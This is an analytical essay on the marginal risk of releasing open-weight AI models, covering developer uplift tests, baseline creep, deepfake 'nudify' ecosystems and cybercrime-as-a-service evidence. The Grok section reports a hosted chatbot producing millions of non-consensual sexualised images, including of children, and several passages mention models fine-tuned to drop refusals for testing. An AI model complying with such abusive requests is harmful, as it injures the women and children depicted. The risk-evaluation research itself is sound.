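Other companies have since tested their own open models in similar ways. The American company Thinking Machines examined whether its models Inkling and Inkling-Small would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. It found these versions comparable to existing open models and published the weights.

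Thinking Machines says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that finding a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling would make existing capabilities easier to use, for instance because people can customise it or it handles images and sound. This usefully adds to OpenAI's approach, but the post gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the comparison was.

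In November 2026, the American company Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a marginal-risk rule: the release should not introduce risk beyond what is already present. Reflection compared Beam with twelve other open models, including gpt-oss, Inkling and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. These are its results on four tests of biological knowledge:

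| Test | Beam | Beam's rank among 13 models | Best score | Reference score for human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% | 33% |
| Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% | 14% |
| Virology | 52% | Joint 3rd | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% | 1st | 61% | 31% |

Beam was in the middle of the group on general biology and near the top on the two tests most relevant to misuse. Its first place means little by itself, because each model answered 100 questions three times and Beam beat GLM-5.2 by one answer in 300. These results support Reflection's judgement that Beam's abilities fall within the range of existing open models.

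Reflection's tests of Beam are weaker evidence about the worst case because Reflection ran them with the model's refusals in place. Beam refused 4.9% of the advanced research problems, and Reflection counted those refusals as wrong answers. OpenAI and Thinking Machines had also tested versions of their models without refusals.

Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific or technical background and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a version of Beam from shortly before its launch and ten used Kimi K3, and none of them knew which model they had. They had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous biological task, with only the model to help them. An expert scored the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work.

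Seventeen of the 20 people scored zero, nine with Beam and eight with Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but one person in the Kimi group scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi group's average would have been about 1.

The trial is some evidence that most people like these can't write a good plan in five hours with either model, but it is too small to show which model is more dangerous. If one novice in 20 could do well with either model, a group of ten would include no such person about 60% of the time, so chance could easily decide which group had the best performer. One non-zero score among ten people, as in the Beam group, is compatible with a true rate of non-zero scores anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

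Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and the difference not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The results support this for most participants, who scored zero and so can't have gained any points from a model. But the trial had no group without AI, so we don't know whether the person who scored 56 would have done as well with a search engine. If most of that score was due to the model, the trial found a large benefit for one novice in 20.

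Refusals could also explain part of the difference between the groups. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If Beam's users scored lower because it refused to help, removing its refusals could close the gap.

Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The rating means Beam doesn't materially help attackers relative to defenders, or materially expand the threats that comparable open models already pose. A dangerous model could therefore still be rated "Limited" if comparable open models were equally dangerous.

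### Small steps that add up

The main objection to these tests is that many small increases can add up to a large one that nobody has assessed. Suppose that 2% of novices could complete a harmful task before any open model existed. Ten developers then publish models one after another, each raising the success rate by 2 percentage points. All ten follow a rule that allows a release if it raises the rate by no more than 3 points compared with what is already available.

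| Release | Success rate | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2nd | 6% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 5th | 12% | 2 points | 10 points |
| 10th | 22% | 2 points | 20 points |

All ten models pass, even though together they make success eleven times as likely. No developer had to decide whether that combined increase was acceptable. If the rule had compared each model with what was available before the first release, the second model would have failed.

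Small steps are also harder to detect. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the first step, from 2% to 4%, but only about 40 in each group for the same chance of detecting the whole rise from 2% to 22%. So a developer that compares its model with the previous one in a small trial will usually find no significant difference, even if the models are becoming steadily more dangerous.

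The general ability of open models has in fact risen in this way. These are Epoch AI's scores for five of them:

| Open-weight model | Release | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2 to 148.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3 to 152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |
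| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

Each model's range overlaps with the next one's, so someone who compared only neighbouring models could have called each pair similar. But the ranges of the first and last models don't overlap, and the rise of 9.4 points between them in eleven months is slightly larger than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These scores don't measure how much the risk of misuse rose, but they show that the standard for "no better than existing open models" can rise a lot in a year.

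Models that pass a marginal test also become part of the baseline for the next one. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with earlier open models before releasing it, and Thinking Machines did the same with Inkling. Reflection then included both among the twelve models it compared with Beam. Williams and colleagues call this kind of gradual increase in the baseline a "boiling frog" effect, and think it could happen even if every company assessed its own contribution correctly.

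Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning in the gpt-oss study. They recommended that developers also consider absolute risk, so that a series of releases doesn't gradually reach a dangerous level. Another remedy is to keep the baseline fixed, as Anthropic does when it measures uplift against the tools of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies don't consistently specify which baseline they use. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a "small" increase is relative to last month's model or to a world without modern AI.

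### When equally capable models are already public

Companies reply that withholding one model achieves little if people can already download others like it. In safety policies that Williams and colleagues reviewed in October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI used similar reasoning to justify weakening their safeguards if a rival's were weaker. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The second promise would be hard to keep for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards.

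In the invented series, the reply is correct for any one developer. If the tenth developer withholds its model, the success rate stays at 20% instead of rising to 22%, so acting alone prevents an increase of only 2 points. But if all the developers had agreed to stop after the fourth release, the rate would have stayed at 10%, which is 12 points lower than after the tenth.

The reply also works only for models that are no better than those already public. A model that is even slightly better than all earlier ones raises the level of capability available to the public. Gpt-oss did not raise the level of general ability, since Alibaba's Qwen3 had scored higher on Epoch AI's index less than two weeks earlier. The argument for releasing it was weaker in laboratory troubleshooting, where it beat the other open models.

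Two models with the same test scores can also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Reflection says that Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing power that many models of its class need, so more people could afford to run it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that the number of applications built on altered open models grew with ease of installation rather than with the number of models published. A developer that compares only test scores could therefore miss some of the help its release adds for attackers.

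Delaying a model's release can be worthwhile even when a rival will soon publish an equal one, if defenders use the time. A few weeks is unlikely to help much against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for, but it could be enough for software companies to fix a set of known flaws, provided they have access to a capable model and their customers install the updates.

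## What deepfake abuse shows about apps and downloadable models

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing something they never did. In most known deepfake abuse, people make sexually explicit images of someone, nearly always a woman or girl, without her consent. Instructions, packaged tools and model weights for making these images have all been public for years, so researchers can see which ones abusers use and what happens when one becomes harder to get, which they can't do for biological weapons.

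But people choose which aid to use, and those who download weights probably have more skill than those who use an app, and perhaps different aims. A difference in what they produce therefore isn't necessarily due to the aid.

### From shared code to apps that need one photograph

The first makers of sexual deepfakes used free face-swapping code. They had to collect pictures of their target and train a model themselves, as Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) recount in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*. They shared code and advice on Reddit until it banned their community in 2018. A dedicated site, MrDeepFakes, opened about a week later. It allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, and users could pay for custom ones.

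Few people did this work while it took this much skill. In 2025, Han and colleagues studied MrDeepFakes, a site that lasted seven years, and its forum. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites their count of 1,880 contributors and 48,734 posts.

In 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that makes pictures from written descriptions. People soon fine-tuned it to depict particular people and shared the fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning could take as few as 20 photographs, and someone who downloaded a finished version didn't need any. Thousands of people could then use one skilled person's work, although they still had to run the model themselves.

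Apps and websites removed that step too, since the user only uploads a photograph. An undressing app that worked only on pictures of women existed in 2019, before open image models were available. The business grew quickly afterwards. By 2023 the research company Graphika had found 34 providers with 24 million visitors in a single month, and concluded that automated services were replacing custom work on niche forums. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 popular websites and found that most explicitly offered to undress women, not people in general.

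South Korea went through a similar change. *My body is not your Porn* (2026) describes a case reported in 2021 in which a middle school pupil commissioned a sexual deepfake of two 15-year-old girls from someone online. It also describes a later chat room with over 220,000 participants, where a bot produced an image from one photograph within seconds.

The victims seem to have changed as well. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes that users of a large anonymous forum posted over 41 days in early 2026. About 56% showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier research. Part of the difference comes from where the researchers looked, because MrDeepFakes allowed only deepfakes of celebrities and this forum doesn't have that rule. The software that sorted the images also misclassified 12 of 100 test pictures. Still,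 there is good reason to expect a shift, because celebrities used to be the easiest targets when deepfakes required many pictures of a person, and now one picture of a classmate is enough.

### What researchers have counted

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) provides the best-known count for model weights. It covers every model that its uploader had tagged "celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, and people had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since November 2022, an average of about 433 downloads per model. Supply was concentrated, with 2,804 people uploading all the models and one person uploading 975 of them.

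Almost all these models imitated real people, but not all were meant for sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". These tags probably understate how many were meant for sexual images, since Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason not to mention that use. In a closer study of 2,083 models from two sites, Hawkins and colleagues found that 96% imitated women.

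A later count is much lower, but it measured something different. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites up to May 2026 for image models whose makers advertised uses that the sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, of which 935 were for imitating real people. Hawkins and colleagues had counted everything with a celebrity tag, whether or not its maker advertised a harmful use, so we can't conclude that the supply fell by 97%. Civitai also banned models of real people between the two counts.

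The broadest survey of packaged tools, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), found 181 websites where users could upload a picture of a real person and get a sexual one back. The sites had about 40 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the largest had 9 million. Most offered a few free images and then charged, typically 10 to 50 cents each. Cui and colleagues cite a lower price of 6 cents from the study by Gibson and colleagues.

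The rise from Graphika's 24 million visitors in 2023 to ISD's 40 million in 2026 is a poor measure of growth, because ISD counted five times as many sites. Someone who visits three sites probably counts as three visitors. Some of ISD's 181 sites are general image editors without adequate safeguards, so part of their traffic is unrelated to abuse.

The same problem is larger for phone apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. According to ISD, people had downloaded them more than 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million. But the download count includes people who wanted the apps for other purposes.

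Daffalla and colleagues searched Apple's and Google's app stores for face-swapping apps. They found 420 and could test 155, using computer-generated pictures of people who don't exist. In results published in May 2026, 109 apps (70%) accepted nude images in all four tests, 16 accepted some and 30 refused every time. None of the 155 advertised this use. The share that accepted nude images every time was 80% in Apple's store and 59% in Google's, perhaps because Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content. The audit didn't measure how many people have misused these apps.

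None of these figures measures how many images people made. Someone who downloads a model once may make thousands of pictures or none, and can pass copies of the model to friends without the site recording it. A visitor to a website may leave without uploading anything. Even a count of images wouldn't show how many victims there were or how badly they were harmed, since one person may appear in hundreds of images and a single image sent around a school can do serious harm.

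Counts of known victims, by contrast, are almost certainly too low. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. But in *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 by the child-protection charity Thorn, one in 17 teenagers said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. At that rate, a school with 1,000 teenagers would have about 60 victims.

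### How people find the tools

Surveys of people who made deepfake nudes are the most direct evidence of what they used. Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth* reports that 2% of 1,200 respondents, or about 24 people, admitted making such images of someone else. Most of them had learned about the tools through app stores, search engines and social media, which suggests they relied on packaged tools rather than model weights or technical forums. But this is a small group of young people willing to admit what they did, and adults with more skill may work differently.

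Website traffic fits the survey reasonably well. ISD traced 161 million visits to the ten most popular sites over three months. About 52% of visitors came directly, for instance by typing the address, while 25% came from search engines and 16% from links on other websites. Social media accounted for under 4%, which seems to conflict with what the young people told Thorn, but someone who hears about a site on social media and types in its address later counts as a direct visitor.

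Different forums attract different users. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 comments from one section of the anonymous forum and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit, all from June to November 2025. On the anonymous forum, 75% of requests for resources were for help generating images oneself, such as adapted models. Users there welcomed links to those models, but 30% of their reactions to links for commercial undressing services were negative. Reddit users mentioned 54 such services, and two thirds of the users who mentioned one also posted a referral link that could earn them credits.

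Model weights would look most important in a survey of technical forums, while apps would look most important in a survey of teenagers. App users probably far outnumber forum users, but forum users produce images for others and adapt the models that others download.

Know-how still matters on those forums. Medeiros and colleagues followed 391 users who posted under a name. Of these, 172 shared images they had made, including 71 who had started in another role, usually just chatting. Of those 71, 40 (56%) had exchanged messages with "educators" before sharing their first image. "Educators" is the researchers' term for people who share guides and answer technical questions.

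This suggests that teaching helps people start, but it doesn't prove it, because someone who has already decided to make images is more likely to ask for help. We would also need to know how many people talked to educators and never made anything. Named users wrote only about 4% of the comments, and the anonymous users who wrote the rest may learn in other ways.

The educators posted links, but they also answered questions and fixed problems, which a printed guide can't do. Someone using an app needs none of this help. Much of the published advice about apps only tells people which one to choose, so it serves as advertising. ISD found articles that rank the apps and videos that promote them.

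People without skill can also ask someone else to do the work. Medeiros and colleagues found that forum members fulfilled only 62 of 17,702 requests for images. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers' software tends to miss replies, but most people who asked seem to have got nothing. They then had a reason to learn to make the images themselves or to find an app.

Paid custom work is more reliable and still exists, though on a much smaller scale than apps. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counted 289 requests for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men on a part of Civitai where users offered rewards for custom work. Only 24 of these requests were openly sexual. Wang and colleagues traced 668 models to a single operation that had completed 914 commissions for custom models.

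### What happened after bans and closures

When a site closes or changes its rules, researchers can use the change as a natural experiment and compare what people did before and after. If the tutorials, tools or model weights that became harder to get were essential, abuse should fall.

Civitai introduced stricter content requirements on 23 April 2025. In May it banned models designed to imitate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, as *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) explains.

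The day after the April change, many harmful models from Civitai appeared on an archive site. Wang and colleagues date nearly half of all April 2025's harmful models to that day. Such a sudden jump looks more like bulk copying than thousands of separate decisions by uploaders. The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, although these counts probably leave out any that Civitai had deleted before the researchers searched.

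After the May ban, users organised to save more than 5,000 of the removed models and put them on another site. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted five months earlier, so this effort alone missed most of them. Other copies also survived. Cui and colleagues examined the explicit models that forum users were sharing in early 2026, nearly all of them through an archive. The original site had deleted 63% of these at least once, but people could still download them.

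The ban seems to have caused some inconvenience. Medeiros and colleagues found that discussion of models and other resources on the anonymous forum rose briefly in July and August 2025. One user complained that, since the ban, people had to make new models privately, and that models of two particular celebrities had become hard to find. The ban probably affected newcomers more than people who already had copies of the models. Nobody measured whether the ban reduced the number of images made.

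MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed a bill against publishing such images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on three other forums. For each deepfake section, they predicted the number of posts from a mix of the forum's other pornographic sections, weighted to match the deepfake section closely before the two events. They estimated the effect as the difference between the actual and predicted numbers.

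They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, where the events should have made little difference. A rank of 1 means the deepfake section differed from its prediction more than any other section did.

| Section | Extra posts per week | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| First forum, deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Second forum, AI-generated images | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Second forum, altered images | +17 | 23 of 43 |
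| Second forum, celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| Anonymous forum, requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

Activity rose clearly in three of the five sections and fell clearly in none. But the study can't separate the effect of the closure from that of the bill, and other events around the same time could also have affected activity. On the first forum, the rise began in March, when British regulators were starting to enforce new rules. The anonymous forum was offline for 11 days in April, and its result concerns requests, which may go unanswered.

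The increase is probably too large to have come only from former MrDeepFakes contributors. Han and colleagues' count works out to about 130 posts a week over the site's lifetime, while the first forum alone gained 737. The site may have been busier near the end, and a post can be anything from one picture to a long video. Even so, better tools or new users probably account for part of the growth. Closing the best-known site didn't stop people from making deepfakes, but activity might have grown faster if the site had stayed open.

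There is less evidence about removing apps. Apple and Google deleted most of the apps that the Tech Transparency Project had reported, but ISD found many in March 2026 by searching for common terms. In June the same searches found none. This is real progress against apps that advertise undressing, but such searches would miss every unsafe app in the audit by Daffalla and colleagues, because none of those apps mentioned undressing. ISD also didn't measure whether people moved from the stores to websites, where most of the same features remained available.

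In October 2025, the most discussed undressing service on Reddit changed its terms so that it could cancel the credits users earned by recruiting others. Mentions of the service dropped sharply, which the company apparently hadn't intended, and many of the rest were complaints about lost credits. Some users switched to competitors. Much of the enthusiasm for these services seems to have depended on rewards, although fewer mentions don't necessarily mean fewer images.

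### Grok and harm from a hosted service

The largest known episode involved Grok, a general-purpose chatbot that the company xAI developed and built into the social network X. Grok could edit pictures people had posted there. From late December 2025, large numbers of users asked it to alter women's own photographs to show the women undressed or in humiliating poses. They often asked in public replies, where the woman could see both the request and the result.

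Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Daffalla and colleagues cite a peak of 6,700 images an hour. These figures conflict, because 3 million in 11 days is an average of over 11,000 an hour, which is higher than the cited peak. The estimates may be based on different definitions of a sexualised image. At either rate, Grok would have produced more images in a few hours than Cui and colleagues found on the anonymous forum in 41 days.

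Grok was easier to reach than the specialist sites, though no one has shown that it was better at making deepfakes. Its users didn't have to find a disreputable website or upload anything, because the photographs and the tool were in the same place. Many had probably never tried to make a deepfake before, like the families in the dubbing example, who would not have attempted a film without the app.

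Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, xAI could also stop the abuse. The company limited image editing to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. ISD found that Grok then appeared to stop complying, though people kept asking it to change women's appearance, in over 33,000 posts in February and over 15,000 in March. Some sexualised images from December were still on X in late March, so blocking new images didn't undo the earlier harm.

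### Whether apps or weights matter more

Apps may matter more than downloadable models because they let many more people do harm. The celebrity models on Civitai were downloaded about 570,000 times a month on average, while the sites in ISD's survey had 40 million visitors a month. The two figures come from different years and measure different things, so their ratio of 70 to 1 is not an estimate of relative harm. Still, even if only one visitor in 20 made an image, that would be 2 million people a month, though this counts people who used several sites more than once each. Thorn's small survey and the Grok episode also suggest that people without technical skill use whatever is easiest to find.

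The argument that model weights contribute to harm is that many apps couldn't exist without them. According to ISD, undressing tools typically run on general open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 public software projects that used the harmful models in their study, and two companies that offered 3,930 of those models as hosted services. Surveys of app users and counts of visitors don't capture this supplier effect.

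Cui and colleagues tried to identify the models from the images themselves, using commercial detection software. It attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to Stable Diffusion models and 15% to Flux, and about 74% of the videos to two open-weight models. The software can identify the model but not who ran it, because an image from a website that uses Stable Diffusion looks the same as one from someone who downloaded the model. Cui and colleagues also had to leave out 2,363 images in which the maker had undressed someone in a real photograph, since the software often classified these as genuine. Undressing apps specialise in this kind of image.

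Better evidence that releasing weights can increase supply comes from August 2024, when the company Black Forest Labs published Flux. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads to Civitai of models that imitate celebrities jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the site's new add-ons for Flux imitated real people. Flux was better than earlier open models and cheaper to adapt, so its release is a plausible cause of the increase, though there is no comparison group. An increase in adapted models also doesn't show that more apps appeared or that more people were harmed.

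Deepfake abuse didn't always require open weights. The undressing app of 2019 came before Stable Diffusion, and many of the apps in the May 2026 audit could offer face-swapping, an older technique, without Stable Diffusion. Grok shows that a company can cause enormous harm with a service it controls. Without open image models, some operators would have trained smaller models or rented access to closed ones. Renting would have been riskier because the provider could have cancelled their accounts.

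There is fairly strong evidence that apps help their users more than weights or tutorials do. A person with one photograph and no technical skill gets very little from a model file or a guide to fine-tuning, but an app gives them everything they need. Weights seem to matter mainly because people use them to build those apps and adapt models for others. Open weights probably made the trade larger, cheaper and harder to close down, but their share of the harm depends on how many operators could have managed without them, which none of these studies measured.

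## What malware kits and cybercrime services show

Criminals were selling ready-made computer attacks long before anyone sold undressing apps, so cybercrime has the longest record of what happens when harmful know-how becomes a product. The harm is also easier to measure, because researchers can count many attacks as they happen, while most studies of deepfakes had to rely on downloads, visits or forum posts.

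### From borrowed programs to rented services

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how the cybercrime trade developed. In the 1980s, a few skilled enthusiasts wrote their own programs for breaking into networks. In the 1990s, beginners started using other people's programs, often with little idea how they worked. The programs were hard to set up, so sellers also began charging for help. Eventually many sellers found it more profitable to run the software themselves and rent out access.

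Four of the best-known products spare their buyers different kinds of work:

| Product | What it does | What it spares the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit | Tries known software flaws on the computers of people who visit a web page | Finding flaws and writing code to use them |
| Phishing kit | Imitates a company's login page and collects what victims type | Designing and programming the fake site |
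| Ransomware as a service | Locks victims' files; its developers usually take a share of any ransom | Writing the software and often handling payments |
| Attack-for-hire site | Floods a chosen target with traffic to knock it offline | Controlling the machines that send the traffic |

Most of these products cover only part of a crime. Someone with a phishing kit still has to reach victims, get past spam filters and turn stolen passwords into money. The attack-for-hire site comes closest to doing everything, because the customer only has to pay and name a target.

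Better defences can also make an old attack tool nearly worthless. Exploit kits became much less useful in the late 2010s, when browsers updated themselves automatically and dropped the add-ons whose flaws the kits had relied on. AI agents, by contrast, may make an old biology tool more useful to novices.

### How much of cybercrime is for sale

If every part of a cybercrime were for sale, a novice with money could put one together without any skill. In *Plug and Prey?*, Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) examined how close the market had come to this. They identified the components that common criminal businesses need, such as malware, a way to spread it and a way to collect the proceeds. They then looked for them in six years of data from eight anonymous online marketplaces, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay, which police closed in 2017.

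"Plug and Prey? Measuring the Commoditization of Cybercrime via Online Anonymous Markets" found most components of cybercrime for sale, but the choice was narrow and sales were often modest. It estimates total revenue of at least $15 million between 2011 and 2017. Almost half came from products for ordinary consumers, such as hacked streaming accounts, which wouldn't help a criminal run a business. Among the services for criminals, those that make stolen money spendable had the most listings and revenue.

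Van Wegberg reached a similar conclusion about the same markets in a doctoral thesis. According to the Dutch-language magazine Computable, the thesis found that aspiring criminals did not yet often buy standard technical components there and still faced considerable barriers, partly because not everything was for sale.

The $15 million figure leaves out forums and private deals, and ransomware developers often recruit their partners privately. The data also end in 2017. But the study is good evidence that a kit for one step isn't enough to carry out the whole crime. It also suggests that criminals often most wanted help with a non-technical step. Hughes and colleagues likewise think that administration, customer management and getting the money out limit most cybercrime businesses more than programming does.

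### What happens when police close attack-for-hire sites

Attack-for-hire sites charge a few tens of dollars a month. Because they are hosted, police can seize them, and researchers can then see whether attacks fall.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of attack records ("booter" is the trade's name for these sites). Most of the data came from honeypots, decoy machines that look useful to attackers and record what they do. The researchers used a statistical model of the number of attacks over time to estimate how far attacks departed from their usual pattern after each police action. They also used attack totals published by the sites themselves.

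Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a later international operation, adding web traffic and users' conversations to several sets of attack records. The two studies found these effects:

| Date | Event | Effect on attacks worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A large hacking forum closed its section for attack services | Fewer attacks for 13 weeks |
| December 2018 | The FBI led a round of seizures and arrests | Down by about a third for at least 10 weeks |
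| December 2022 | Police in several countries seized dozens of sites | Down by 20–40% for about six weeks |
| May 2023 | Police seized a second, smaller group of sites | Almost none |

Closing single booter sites had only brief effects, and well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. More than half of the sites seized in December 2022 came back under new addresses, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers, reports that the two largest services survived both waves of takedowns and remained steady. In some of the data, attacks eventually rose above their earlier level.

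These falls show how much customers depended on the service. Instructions for such attacks stayed public, so attacks would hardly have dropped if most customers could have followed them. The fall of a third probably understates this dependence, because many sites stayed open and some customers must have switched services at once. The fall was short-lived because someone else could offer the same service. Forum posts did not visibly fall after MrDeepFakes closed.

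Many of the customers also seem to have been easy to deter. In late 2017 and early 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for these services that using them was illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. The comparison covers only two countries, but if the advertisements caused the difference, the people they deterred were probably not determined criminals.

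The services are also vulnerable on the supply side. A service can have thousands of unskilled customers but depend on a few people to manage its servers. That work takes moderate skill but is tedious and brings little status, so these people could easily decide to do something else. Collier and colleagues suggest that police target them.

### Mirai and the release of source code

The nearest parallel in cybercrime to publishing model weights is the release of Mirai's source code, which nobody could withdraw once people had copied it. Mirai took over poorly protected devices, such as cameras and home routers, and used them to flood targets with traffic. Its creators posted the code on a forum at the end of September 2016, probably to make it harder to prove that they were behind Mirai.

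*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) tracks the botnet over seven months using decoy machines, internet scans and records of attack commands. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours in August 2016, then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. After its source code was released, it peaked at about 600,000 in late November. The researchers found 33 separate groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests that many people were running their own versions.

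In October 2016, someone used one of those versions, a different one from that used in the first big attacks, to attack Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Many popular sites became hard to reach. The peak in November came after someone modified the code to use a recently published flaw in home routers, so published instructions made the previously released code more powerful.

The release's effect on total harm is less clear. Mirai had already infected hundreds of thousands of devices and carried out some of the largest attacks then on record before anyone published the code. There is no comparison group, and someone might have written a similar program anyway, since Mirai mainly relied on devices whose owners had never changed the factory password. The new operators also competed for the same devices, and the number infected had fallen to roughly 100,000 by February 2017.

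The release clearly increased the number of people who could run such an attack, but did not permanently increase the number of infected devices. Police could arrest the original creators but could not withdraw the code, which other people kept modifying.

Mirai was built for attacks, whereas a language model needs further instructions or software before it can attack anything. This suggests that publishing model weights adds less to harm than publishing attack code. But Mirai's operators were competing for a limited number of devices, while any number of people can run copies of a model without interfering with one another. This suggests that whatever publishing weights adds to harm may last longer.

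### Whether published exploit code leads to attacks

An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a software flaw. Security researchers often publish exploit code to prove that a flaw is real. Most of it works like a set of instructions, because the reader has to understand it, adapt it and find a suitable target.

Attackers use software flaws with public exploit code far more often than flaws without it. *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) examined about 76,000 flaws from 2009 to 2018. Exploit code was public for 12.8% of them, and attackers had used 5.5%. About half of the flaws they used had public exploit code, so attackers used roughly 21% of the flaws with such code and 3% of the others, a ratio of about seven to one.

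That ratio does not measure the effect of publishing code. A serious flaw in popular software attracts both researchers and criminals, so it would probably have more published code and more attacks even if neither caused the other. Sometimes researchers write the code because they have seen an attack. Defenders also learn from published code what to look for, which makes them more likely to notice an attack.

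*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) makes a better comparison, between attacks on software flaws announced to everyone immediately (full disclosure) and attacks on flaws reported through a limited channel that gives the software's maker time to respond. Full disclosure brought the first attack forward and spread attacks to more targets, but it did not increase the total volume of attacks. The people reporting the flaws chose the channel, so the two kinds of flaw may have differed in other ways. Full disclosure also covers more than exploit code. Still, the result suggests that instructions affected the timing and targets of attacks more than their number.

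More recently, the security company Rapid7 reported that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). This could be because attackers read what defenders publish, but it could also be because vendors disclosed flaws in response to attacks that had already begun.

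Fake entries are making published exploits harder to count, and a growing count doesn't necessarily mean more uplift. The security company VulnCheck reviewed over 20,000 public exploits and analyses in 2025 and 17,800 in 2026 by mid-August, a monthly rate about 40% higher. But *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear for well-known flaws. Entries on the code-sharing site GitHub were usually rejected because they contained no exploit code. Some of this material could waste a novice's time.

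### Twice as many known flaws in 2026

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws added to the public CVE catalogue in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

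This steady share is less comforting than it sounds. If attackers exploit 1.4% of twice as many flaws, they exploit twice as many, or about 1,400 instead of 670. Other lists show a smaller increase:

- Published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws rose by 37%, according to the Cisco Talos figures in Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.
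- Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. That is a monthly rate about two thirds higher.

These lists use different rules, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but all of them show one. The scoreboard Zero Day Clock does not calculate the share of recorded flaws that have been exploited, partly because more organisations can now add entries to the catalogue, which raises the number of recorded flaws without making anyone less safe. Attackers have also had less time to exploit recent flaws.

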